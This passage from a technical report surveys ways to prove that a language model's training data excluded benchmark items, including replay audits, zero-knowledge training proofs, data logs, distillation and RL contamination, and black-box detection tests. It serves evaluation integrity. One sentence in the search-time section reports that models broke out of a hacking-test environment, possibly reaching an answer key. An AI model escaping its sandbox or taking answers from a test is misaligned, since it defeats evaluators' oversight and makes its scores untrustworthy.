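An auditor could therefore require more replays late in training. Replaying every step in the last tenth of pretraining and all of fine-tuning would add a little over a tenth to the computation, if fine-tuning is short. Replay would then catch any false step in those phases, provided the step leaves a visible trace and the attesting program is sound. A developer would have to cheat earlier and lose much of the benefit.

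Heavy contamination might still survive. Bordt and colleagues found that a small model could forget 144 exposures after training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of fresh text, but *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a larger model, still found a significant effect at that point. To have a 95% chance of catching a single step with such contamination, the program would have to replay 95% of all steps, which would nearly double the computation.

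## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

If an auditor's program replays 1% of the training steps, a developer who falsifies one step has a 99% chance of escaping detection. A zero-knowledge proof of every step would reduce that chance to almost zero. The auditor would see neither the data nor the weights, and would not have to trust a program running on the developer's computers. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the pretraining of a large language model, because proving a step takes thousands of times as long as running it.

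### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers, so the developer first has to write the training step in that form. Take a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $y$ as $wx$. For one training example, the step computes a prediction $p$, an error $e$, a gradient $g$ (the direction and size of the correction) and a new weight $w'$:

$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = ex, \qquad w' = w - \tfrac{1}{10}\,g.$$

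With $w = 2$, $x = 3$ and $y = 7$, the prediction is 6, the error is −1, the gradient is −3 and the new weight is 2.3. To avoid the fraction, the developer counts weights and targets in tenths, so that $w = 20$ and $y = 70$. The gradient becomes −30, and the last equation becomes

$$10w' = 10w - g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 230 = 200 + 30.$$

Proof systems also replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime. If the prime were 97, the gradient would become 67, and both sides of the last equation would become 36.

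Anyone who had all the numbers could check the four equations directly. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to the numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations without revealing the numbers. A language model needs a huge number of equations of the same kinds, since a matrix multiplication is a long list of sums of products. For functions such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

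### Making the corpus root an input

The equations above hold for any $x$ and $y$, including a benchmark question and its answer. To restrict them to the committed corpus, the developer adds the hash computations of an inclusion proof. For step $t$, the auditor sees only the corpus root, a hash $c_t$ of the model's state before the step, and a hash $c_{t+1}$ of its state afterwards. The developer proves that it knows a batch of samples and two sets of weights for which:

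1. every sample in the batch opens to a leaf under the root;
2. the declared training rule, applied to the old weights and the batch, gives the new weights;
3. the old and new weights, with the optimizer state, match $c_t$ and $c_{t+1}$.

Each step starts from the hash that ended the previous step, so the proofs form a chain from $c_0$ to the final model. The developer can compress the chain into one short proof for the whole run by proving that it checked the earlier proofs.

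A complete chain of proofs prevents the developer from training on undeclared data. To train on a benchmark item, the developer would need an inclusion proof for it under the same root used to prove the item absent. Nobody can produce both proofs in a search tree, a sparse tree or an accumulator. In a sorted tree, the unsorting attack would make this possible, so somebody still has to verify the order. The developer also cannot train secretly between two steps, because the next step would start from weights that do not match the recorded hash.

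The data check adds little work. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates that a 30-level Merkle path needs about 1,500 equations with Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. With SHA-256, a path of only 20 levels needs about 150,000. The developer would therefore build the tree with a hash like Poseidon, and the evaluator would have to hash the benchmark in the same way.

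### Where data can still get in

As with replay, a chain of clean steps can start from contaminated weights, so the chain has to start from random weights derived from a public seed. Every later phase of training needs its own data root and proofs, and has to start from the hash where the previous phase ended. The developer still has to link the text used in training to the canonical form used in the absence proofs.

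*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hashes each training example together with a note of its source, its licence and the program that cleaned it. Each hash is a leaf in a hash tree. The scheme works well for proving that a sample was in the dataset, but an evaluator who has only the benchmark question cannot compute the leaf, because it depends on the note. The same question with a different note would have a different hash, so the developer could prove one hash absent while training on the question under another. An exclusion claim would need a second tree, built without the notes, and a proof linking it to the first. Similarly, the hash of the cleaning program identifies the program but does not prove that the developer ran it.

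### From small networks to adapters

Sun and Zhang, who ran the early tests of absence proofs on CIFAR-10, also built *zkDL* (2023), which proved one update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. In 2024, ZKAudit, used for the copyright audit of flower photographs, proved the fine-tuning of small image models. Its developer publishes the commitments to the training data in sorted order. *ZKLLMPOT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists ZKAudit's proving time as 328 seconds per training iteration on a network with 3.5 million parameters. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took 882 seconds on a network with 10.1 million.

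Researchers extended these proofs to language models by proving only part of the training. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, the developer freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. The developer commits to the frozen weights once, then proves only the updates to the adapters.

Akgül and colleagues built such a system and report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving time per step for sequences of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. One of their datasets has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps at their batch size of 64, so proving one pass over it would take about 15 to 27 hours. Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, which makes the timings hard to compare with those of other systems.

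The system replaces ordinary arithmetic with whole numbers and approximate functions, and accepts each new weight if it lies within a set tolerance of the exact result. A dishonest developer could use that tolerance to push every weight in a chosen direction, a little at each step. By default the system keeps 14 binary digits after the point, so its smallest unit is $2^{-14}$. If the tolerance were only one such unit, a weight could drift by

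$$3{,}125 \times 2^{-14} \approx 0.19$$

over the run, which is large for an adapter weight. Nobody seems to have tested whether a developer could teach a model a benchmark this way, but a proof of exclusion should either rule it out or use exact arithmetic.

Xia and colleagues give a better idea of the time and memory required, because they ran several published systems themselves. One of these, VeriLoRA, took 253 seconds to prove a LoRA step for a model of 7 billion parameters with 2,048 tokens, about 11,000 times as long as ordinary training. For 13 billion parameters, it took 327 seconds and used 56 GB of graphics memory, too much for a 40 GB card. The auditor needed another 40 to 47 seconds to check each proof.

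Much of the overhead has two causes. Graphics processors are built for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, while VeriLoRA's equations use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to commit to every intermediate value and open those commitments later. Xia and colleagues cite 2.9 TB of memory, allocated layer by layer, for a single LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Pretraining would be even harder to prove. LoRA freezes the base weights, so the developer can commit to them once and reuse that commitment at every step. In VeriLoRA, this commitment took 156 to 554 seconds. Pretraining changes all the weights at every step, so the developer would have to commit to them again each time.

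| System | What the developer proves | Model size | Proving time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | one full update | 10 million | under 1 second | measured |
| ZKAudit | one full update | 3.5 million | 328 seconds | measured |
| Kaizen | one full update | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | measured |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | one adapter update | not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | measured |
| VeriLoRA | one adapter update | 13 billion | 327 seconds | measured |
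| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | one full update, checked at random points | 405 billion | 7 hours on 1,024 processors | estimated |
| zkLLMPoT | the finished model's loss on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | sum of separate measurements |

The systems used different hardware and different networks, so the times show only rough orders of magnitude.

### A design for frontier pretraining

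Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a proof of training that accounts for rounding on graphics processors. These processors round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total is then 1,010. Earlier systems avoid the problem by converting the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the processors would normally run. The new design writes the rounding rules as equations, using about 90 equations per multiplication and addition.

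At that rate, one training step of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, would need about $5.5 \times 10^{18}$ equations. A cluster of 1,024 processors that proves a billion equations per second would take 174 years. The design therefore checks only a sample of the results:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
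2. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results, such as the output of each layer.
3. A device on the cables between the computers records hashes of the traffic, so that the developer cannot invent a run that never took place.
4. The auditor picks a step and random entries in its results. The developer runs that step again and proves that those entries are correct.

The auditor checks 4,605 entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, all of them escape with probability

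$$0.99^{4{,}605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

Sampling cuts the proof of a full step to an estimated 7 hours and $14,000. At that price, proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, compared with about $100 million for the training itself. The authors suggest combining 10 full-step checks with about 10,600 smaller ones, which would cost $326,000.

For an exclusion claim, this has the same weakness as replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who checks $k$ of $T$ steps catches a single false step with a probability of roughly $k/T$. Ten full checks would have a 0.01% chance of catching it, and 1,000 would have a 1% chance and cost about $14 million. Unlike replaying 1% of the steps, those 1,000 checks would keep the developer's data and weights secret, but they would be no more likely to catch a benchmark hidden in one step. The device on the cables does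 not help much, because the developer could train on the benchmark using other machines and load the result as the outcome of one false step.

The design works better for its main purpose, enforcing limits on the computation used in training, because violations of such limits tend to be large. If a developer secretly doubled its dataset, seven random checks of the training inputs would expose this with 99% probability.

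The developer keeps the description of the training procedure private but must write it in a fixed vocabulary of operations, and the proof fails if the description contains anything else. This would prevent the developer from hiding the benchmark as a constant in the training program, a risk in Liu and Sharma's system.

Most of this design has not been built. The paper reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors was 1.6% to 8.2% slower when every operation had to be exactly repeatable, but its proving costs are estimates, not measurements. Nobody has yet proved the gradient computation of even a million-parameter transformer in the processors' own arithmetic, which the paper calls the riskiest of its 13 open problems. The paper's estimate for a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months. The design also commits to the starting weights without proving that they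 are random, and does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

### A proof that leaves out the training

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) tries to avoid this overhead by linking a model to its dataset without proving any training steps. It reports proofs for language models in under a second.

In their system, an authority such as a hospital signs the root of an approved dataset. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the data and calculates $\Delta W$, the change in its weights. It then derives a list of pseudorandom numbers $v$ from its commitments to the signed record, multiplies each entry of $\Delta W$ by the matching entry of $v$, and sums the products to get $B$. The proof shows that the signature is valid, that $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two models, and that $B$ is correct.

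Suppose $v = (3, 5)$ and training on the approved data changes the weights by $(2, -1)$. Then $B = 6 - 5 = 1$. If the developer trains on a benchmark instead and the weights change by $(7, 4)$, then $B = 21 + 20 = 41$. The second proof is as valid as the first, because none of the equations involves a training example or a gradient.

The equations that Namazi and colleagues describe show that the developer had a signed record and a pair of models. They do not establish the paper's claim that a valid proof implies that the approved dataset influenced the model, because the model may never have seen that dataset. They also cannot rule out undeclared data.

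### Can an outcome proof rule out extra data?

A step proof covers how the developer produced the weights, while an outcome proof covers a property of the finished weights. The computation needed for an outcome proof therefore does not grow with the length of the training run. An outcome proof can support an exclusion claim only if training on undeclared data would necessarily change that property.

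For some simple models it would. Tan and colleagues (2025) proposed proving that a model lies close to the mathematical optimum for the committed data, a property they call optimum vicinity. This applies to convex problems, such as many forms of regression, which have no misleading local optima. If the error $L$ also curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, there is a single best model $w^*$, and a small gradient guarantees that $w$ is close to it:

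$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}{\mu}.$$

For example, a model might be a single number fitted to the data 2, 4 and 6. If the error is half the average squared distance, the best value is 4, $\mu$ is 1, and the gradient at $w$ is $w - 4$. A developer with $w = 4.01$ can prove that the model is within 0.01 of the optimum. If the developer had also trained on an undeclared 10, the model would have moved to 5.5, where the gradient on the committed data is 1.5, and the proof would fail. An undeclared 4 would go unnoticed, but it would have no effect on the model. So the proof limits how much undeclared data can influence the result, which is nearly as useful for a benchmark as proving that there was no such data.

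The argument fails for language models. It requires that the committed data determine a single best model, but many different settings of a neural network's weights fit the same data about equally well. It also requires that undeclared data worsen the fit to the committed data, but a benchmark is a tiny addition to a corpus, and a large model can memorise it while predicting everything else as well as before. Developers also stop training well before the model reaches an optimum, so an honest developer might not be able to prove that the gradient is small.

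zkLLMPoT, a system by Liang and colleagues, handles language models but proves a different outcome. The auditor chooses a measure, usually the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), and a range of acceptable values. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts.

To infer exclusion from this proof, the auditor would have to accept that the committed weights have the stated loss on those texts, which the proof establishes. The auditor would also have to accept that the developer did not prepare the model for the texts. The order of events ensures this if the texts are new, but not if they come from public web pages that may already be in the corpus.

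The remaining premise is false because training on the committed corpus is not the only way to produce an acceptable loss. A clean model and one that has also memorised a benchmark can have the same loss on new text, and both would pass. The equations do not include the training corpus, so a developer could pass without committing to one.

The auditor could use the benchmark questions as the test texts. Liang and colleagues suggest treating an unusually low loss on a text as a sign that the model memorised it. The proof would guarantee that the developer reported the loss honestly, but the auditor would still have to infer contamination from the loss, a statistical signal that does not reveal every case.

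Liang and colleagues estimated the reported times by measuring the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models, and adding up the results. For some operations, they interpolated between measured sizes. The totals were 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion.

### Linking the proved weights to the scored model

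A complete chain of step proofs ends with a hash of the final weights. The easiest case is when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then hash the file, compare the result with the hash in the proof, and run the benchmark on those weights. The file has to match exactly. Developers usually release models in 16-bit floating-point format, while most proofs cover an integer version, so the developer has to release the version in the proof or prove that it converted the weights correctly.

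A reader must also be able to compute the hash from the weights. Akgül and colleagues first describe it as a plain hash of the model, but then give a formula that combines the previous hash with the latest update, the learning rate and details of the batch. Someone who downloads the model cannot check a hash computed this way without extra information from the developer.

If the weights stay private, the evaluator sees only answers from the developer's server, which might come from a different model. The developer can attach a proof of inference, which shows that the model with the committed weights produced a given output. Xia and colleagues list a reported time of 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with prompts of that length would take about nine days on one processor. Newer systems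 may be much faster. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take under three hours.

The auditor can request proofs for a random sample of the answers. If the developer commits to all the answers before the auditor picks 50 at random, the auditor has a 99.5% chance of catching a developer who took 10% of the answers from another model.

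An outcome proof can also directly link the model in the proof to the benchmark score. With zkLLMPoT, the auditor can use benchmark questions as the test texts and have the developer prove how much probability the model gives to the correct answers. At 131 seconds per question, 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model. The developer sees the questions, so the evaluator can use a private benchmark this way only once.

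An outcome proof is most useful for questions written after the developer committed to the weights. The dates already establish that the training corpus excluded those questions, and the proof shows that the dated weights produced the score. The developer can keep the weights private and does not have to prove any training steps.

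## Training data generated or selected during the run

A developer has to hash a text to include it in a Merkle tree, so a root published before training covers only texts that already exist. Much of a model's training data appears later. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Later attempts depend on the adjusted weights, so nobody can list the attempts in advance. An absence proof against the original root would still be valid but would not cover the later text.

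### Committing batch by batch

The developer can instead commit to each batch of new data just before training on it:

1. Before the run, the evaluator commits to the benchmark.
2. The developer converts each new batch to canonical form, hashes it and adds the batch's root to a public log.
3. The developer or evaluator checks the logged texts against the benchmark. The developer removes any matches and logs the removals.
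4. The developer trains on the remaining texts and logs a hash of the new weights.

The developer can do the check alone if the benchmark is public, but if it is private, the evaluator can prove that each committed text is absent from it. At the speeds in Sharma's thesis, proving this for four million texts would take 7 to 13 hours and produce 80 GB of proofs. That is manageable for the later phases of training but not for a whole pretraining corpus.

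The tape in Liu and Sharma's replay system is already a log of this kind, with a hash of the data at every update.

### Showing that the log only grew

A developer who could edit the log might delete a batch after someone found a benchmark item in it. Public logs of website certificates have to prevent the same kind of tampering, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a protocol that lets anyone audit them. Each log is a Merkle tree with its entries in order of arrival, and a *consistency proof* shows that a later tree contains all the entries of an earlier one, unchanged.

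Suppose the log has three batches with hashes $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and later grows to six. The two roots are

$$\text{root}_3 = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_3), \qquad \text{root}_6 = H\big(H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}) \,\|\, h_{56}\big).$$

The consistency proof consists of $h_{12}$, $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{56}$. The auditor hashes $h_{12}$ and $h_3$ together to get the old root, then combines all four values to get the new root. If the developer had replaced the second batch, $h_{12}$ would change and no longer give the old root. For a log of 100,000 batches, the proof needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

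The developer could still keep two logs, showing one to the auditor and the other to the public. Laurie explains in an earlier draft that people can detect this by comparing the roots they received and asking for consistency proofs between them.

A tree in order of arrival, like any unsorted tree, cannot prove absence efficiently. The developer therefore also needs to keep a sparse tree of all the texts so far and log its root after every batch. To show that a new text was added to the sparse tree and nothing else changed, the developer sends the auditor the path to that text's leaf. The auditor computes the root from this path twice, first with the leaf empty and then with it filled, and checks that the results match the old and new roots. These paths total less than 3 GB for four million texts in a tree of their own, and would total about 11 TB for ten billion.

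### Keeping absence proofs up to date

An absence proof holds only for the root it was made against. Take the toy sparse tree from earlier, with documents at 0010, 0111 and 1101 and a benchmark item at 1001. The proof consisted of two hashes, $h_0$ for the half of the tree that begins with 0 and $h_{11}$ for the quarter that begins with 11. What happens when the developer adds a document depends on its address:

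- At 0100, only $h_0$ changes, so the developer replaces that hash in the proof.
- At 1010, the quarter that begins with 10 is no longer empty. The auditor now has to start from the empty pair 100, and the developer has to add the hash of the neighbouring pair 101.
- At 1001, the new document is the benchmark item, and no proof is possible.

In the third case, the old proof still passes against the old root, so the auditor should accept only proofs against the last root the developer logged before finalizing the weights.

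With an RSA accumulator, the developer can use Li and colleagues' method to update an absence proof from the new documents alone. Updating the proof after every batch takes about as much total computation as producing it once at the end.

The developer can also give each batch its own accumulator and prove absence from each one. These proofs never need updating because logged batches do not change. With the 144-byte pairing-based proofs of Srinivasan and colleagues, the proofs for a whole benchmark would total 14 MB across 100,000 batches. If each batch has 100,000 documents, the published setup is also about 14 MB, compared with 1.4 TB for a single accumulator over all ten billion documents.

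### Changing mixtures and continued crawling

Developers often change the proportions of web text, code and other sources during a run. If all the sources exist beforehand, the developer can commit to the whole pool of documents, with one leaf per document. An item absent from the pool is also absent from every mixture drawn from it. But if the pool contains a copy of a benchmark item that the developer never selected, the developer can't use the pool's root to prove the item was excluded, and has to commit to each batch after selecting it.

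A developer that keeps crawling the web during training can commit to each crawl once it is complete, with each cleaned page as a leaf. A proof that one crawl excludes benchmark items is poor evidence about the next crawl. For example, GSM8K matches jumped between two Common Crawl releases.

Choi and colleagues extend their seed method, which derives the training order from the data, to datasets that arrive one after another. The developer computes a new seed from each dataset and continues training in the order that seed determines. Each dataset must be fixed before training on it starts, and must be large enough that the developer cannot get a convenient order by trying many seeds. The developer may choose a 32-bit number as part of the seed, which allows 4.3 billion tries. Twelve documents have only 479 million possible orders, so the developer could probably get any order it wanted, whereas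 fifty documents have about $3 \times 10^{64}$ possible orders.

### Synthetic text and contaminated teachers

Developers also train on exercises, explanations and solutions written by other language models. Each finished text is a leaf, and the developer can commit to it at any time before training on it. The source material in the prompts also needs leaves, because if a model rewrites a web page that contains a benchmark question, the new version will probably pass an exact-match check, but checking the original page can reveal the leak.

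Clean sources and outputs do not rule out contamination. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that this can indirectly bring even access-restricted benchmarks into training.

In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained teacher models on the test questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, then trained student models to imitate them on MedMCQA, a separate set of medical exam questions. A two-layer student scored 73.94% on GPQA, while the same kind of model trained on MedMCQA without a teacher scored 25.76%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When reading-comprehension questions replaced the medical ones, the student still scored 69.16%.

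These students learned from both text and the teacher's logits, the numerical scores it gave to every possible answer. A developer who buys only text from another company's model gets less information.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested transfer through text alone. They trained a teacher on GPQA questions, had it answer 3,000 unrelated general questions, and trained a student, Qwen3-0.6B, on the answers. The student's GPQA score rose from 26.26% to 31.31%. With a clean teacher, which had not trained on GPQA, the score stayed at 26.26%. When the GPQA-trained teacher wrote only sequences of numbers, the student scored 29.80%, compared with 28.28% after training on a clean teacher's numbers.

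The test has 198 questions, so the contaminated teacher's answers were worth ten extra correct answers and its numbers only three. Most of the results come from single training runs, and chance alone can move a score on 198 questions by about three points. The evidence for transfer through ordinary text is better than for transfer through numbers, because all four students in the experiment gained, by 4.8 points on average. (On ARC-Challenge, a science test for schools, the same student gained 7.25 points, but its teacher had seen only the official training questions, so this was not a test leak.)

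An absence proof over the student's training texts cannot detect contamination from a teacher model that trained on the benchmark, because the texts themselves contain no benchmark items. The developer has to extend the exclusion claim to the teacher's training data, and to the data of any model that taught the teacher. A developer who rents the teacher from another company needs that company's cooperation. This extension is unnecessary if the teacher's weights are older than the benchmark, because the teacher cannot have trained on it. The log should therefore record which model wrote each text, with a hash of its weights if possible.

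### Reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer can commit to the problems, their reference answers and the grading programs. The developer can commit to the model's attempts only after the model has written them, but must log them before the weight update that uses them. Each problem needs its own leaf, because an evaluator cannot compute the hash of a record that also contains the model's attempt.

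The seed method of Choi and colleagues does not extend to reinforcement learning. To write a text that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a developer must know the weights at the moment of training on it. With a fixed dataset, the seed determines the training order, so the developer does not know those weights when choosing the texts. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the current weights before logging each batch, and could add a specially written text and present it as the model's own attempt.

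Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, built checks that would make this harder. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts generated by outside contributors' untrusted computers. Each computer committed to the model's internal state at every 32nd token, which slowed generation by about 1%. A validator then ran the finished text through the model and compared the results with those commitments. This check was up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

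This comparison would accept any text that someone had fed through the right model, so the validator also checked how likely the model was to choose each token. A pasted benchmark solution would probably contain some very unlikely tokens. A formula based on the computer's address and the training step selected the problems, so that contributors could not pick easy ones.

In INTELLECT-2, the trainer checks the contributors, but verifying an exclusion claim would require an auditor to check the trainer. The auditor would need access to the weights at every step it examined. A developer could also generate many attempts and log only the ones it wanted, unless a fixed rule determined which to keep.

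Benchmark knowledge can also enter through the rewards. Many developers use a reward model, a second neural network that scores the attempts. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a score came from a reward model with committed weights and belongs to a particular request. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to produce and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check. At that rate, one prover would need 6 to 26 years to prove the rewards for four million attempts, so an auditor would have to rely on proofs for a sample of them.

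The proof starts after the text has been converted into tokens and then into numbers, so the auditor must separately check that the scored text matches the text in the log. The proof also does not show what data the reward model was trained on. A reward model trained on the benchmark could favour the right answers, as a contaminated teacher could.

Reinforcement learning can also raise a score by drawing on earlier contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined reports of large gains in mathematics from training with little or no correct feedback. It found the gains mainly in Qwen2.5 models and rarely in Llama models, and traced them to benchmark items in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. A reinforcement learning log that contains no benchmark items is therefore of little use without a proof that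 the pretraining data excluded them too.

### Web pages fetched during training

Some models learn to use a search tool during reinforcement learning and may open a page that contains a benchmark question and its answer. Each leaf is the text of a page as the model received it. The developer can commit to a page only after fetching it, but a filter between the tool and the model can log the page and check it against the benchmark before the model receives it. Pages change, so the developer has to keep the full text for later audits.

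A fetched page can affect the model's weights even if the training program ignores the model's predictions for the page's text. If the model copies the answer from the page and gets a reward, the weight update makes that answer more likely.

An auditor may also want proof that a page came from the website named in the log. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied computations that rely on an outside source, such as the web. They proved, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, that no zero-knowledge proof system can cover all such computations. However, an efficient proof is always possible if the source signs each answer. Ordinary encrypted web connections do not produce a signature on the page that a third party could check.

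An exclusion claim does not need this proof, because a text's origin doesn't matter if the text is in the log. A bigger problem is that the developer could fetch a page with benchmark answers and leave it out of the log.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices on a data centre's network cables that hash all traffic. The hashes would form a record that does not depend on the developer's own log. A verifier could later pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility on site. The proposal is a working draft intended for agreements between rival states, and it assumes guards, inspections and continuous physical monitoring.

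### Search during the test

A model that can search the web while taking a test may find answers there that were in none of its training data, so no claim about training data covers this case. *Benchmark Contamination* treats answers found this way as a property of a single test run, so the person who reports the score has to document the conditions of that run.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this contamination on six medical benchmarks, mainly with the search agent Tongyi Deep Research. The agent found pages that revealed the answer for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, and answered over 95% of those questions correctly. The researchers estimate that leaks raised overall scores by up to 4%. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA,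 another medical benchmark.

Blocking web access prevents this kind of search, but answers may also be inside the test environment, such as in a code repository's version history. A model may also break out of the environment. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, models did so in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. The evaluator therefore needs to keep and review a record of what the model opened.

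### What the developer can prove in each case

The proofs in this table cover only texts that match a benchmark item under the agreed rule, so paraphrases can still pass.

| Data | What to commit to, and when | What the developer can prove | What the developer cannot prove this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing mixture | every document in the pool, before the run | the item is absent from every mixture drawn from the pool | exclusion, if an unused document in the pool contains the item |
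| Continued crawling | each cleaned page, after the crawl and before training on it | the item is absent from all logged crawls | absence from later crawls |
| Synthetic text | each text and its source material, before training on it | the item is absent from both | that the teacher never learned the benchmark |
| Reinforcement learning | problems and answers before the run, attempts before each update | the item is absent from the problems and attempts | that the rewards carry no benchmark knowledge |
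| Pages fetched during training | the text as received, before the model reads it | the item is absent from the logged pages | that the log includes every page |
| Search during the test | queries and pages, during the test | the item is absent from the pages logged in that run | anything about the training data |

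## Testing the finished model as an independent check

Testing the finished model can detect traces of data that an absence proof misses, such as an undeclared batch or, in some cases, paraphrases of benchmark items. The auditor needs little from the developer beyond query access to the model. But the results are statistical, and a test that finds nothing may have been too weak.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

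Benchmark authors usually publish their questions in a file, in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a test on this. The auditor joins the questions into one long text, gets the probability that the model assigns to it, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. With 99 shuffles, such a model has a one in 100 chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than all the others.

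Lower error rates would take far more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into about 50 runs of neighbouring questions. For each run $i$, they compute

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders}),$$

and test whether the average of the $s_i$ is above zero.

To see how many copies the test needs, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection began at around four copies. In Bordt and colleagues' model of similar size, four copies raised accuracy by 16 points, so a score can be badly inflated before this test becomes reliable.

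Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks. The clearest signal was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a science test, with a p-value of 0.001. They considered this borderline because they had run so many tests.

The auditor needs the model's log probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary, and Oren and colleagues suspected that it was not in at least 14 of MMLU's test files. A developer can evade the test by shuffling the questions before training on them.

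### Planting marked questions

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2025) avoids these problems by marking the benchmark before its release. The evaluator adds questions containing set phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling", and randomly chooses one answer for each phrase, which all the added questions with that phrase share. A model that trains on the benchmark learns to link each phrase to its answer. The evaluator later asks the model the added questions and counts a phrase as active if the model's most common answer to questions containing it is the assigned one.

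A clean model cannot know the random choices. With ten answer options, each mark is active by chance with probability 1/10, even if the model always picks option A when unsure. The chance that a clean model shows at least seven of eight active marks is

$$8 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9 + 0.1^8 = 7.3 \times 10^{-7},$$

or 0.000073%. The evaluator only needs to see the model's answers.

Cheng and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with one question in ten marked. After one pass, each model showed seven or eight active marks out of eight, compared with at most one beforehand. When they mixed in more than three times as many questions from another benchmark, the models still showed five to eight active marks.

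These experiments covered only fine-tuning. In pretraining, a marked file would be a far smaller share of the data, and its marks might not survive. The method also cannot protect a benchmark that is already public. A developer who notices the phrases can delete them, and paraphrasing would probably remove them by accident, so Cheng and colleagues do not promise to catch every contaminated model.

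### Testing for absence by rank correlation

A model that passes either test may still have trained on the benchmark. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method meant to give positive evidence that a model did not train on a set of documents. It relies on the observation that documents tend to rank similarly in difficulty for two models that have not trained on them. Training on the documents disturbs this ranking because the hardest ones become easier.

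PRISM scores each document by its least predictable tokens and compares the models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of documents and $d$ is the difference between a document's two ranks. Suppose a reference model ranks five documents 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A clean model that ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 has a correlation of 0.9 with it, while a contaminated one that ranks them 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 has a correlation of 0.3. In the real experiments, further training that included the test documents lowered a small model's correlation with a reference from 0.82 to 0.45 on scientific papers.

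To judge whether a correlation is high enough, the auditor needs a reference model known to be clean, such as one older than the benchmark. The auditor trains a copy of this model on the benchmark and also trains it to imitate the model under test. The copy stands in for a version of the tested model that had seen the benchmark. PRISM reports that the benchmark was absent from the training data if the tested model's ranking is significantly closer to the reference model's than to the copy's. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Like the order test, PRISM needs log probabilities.

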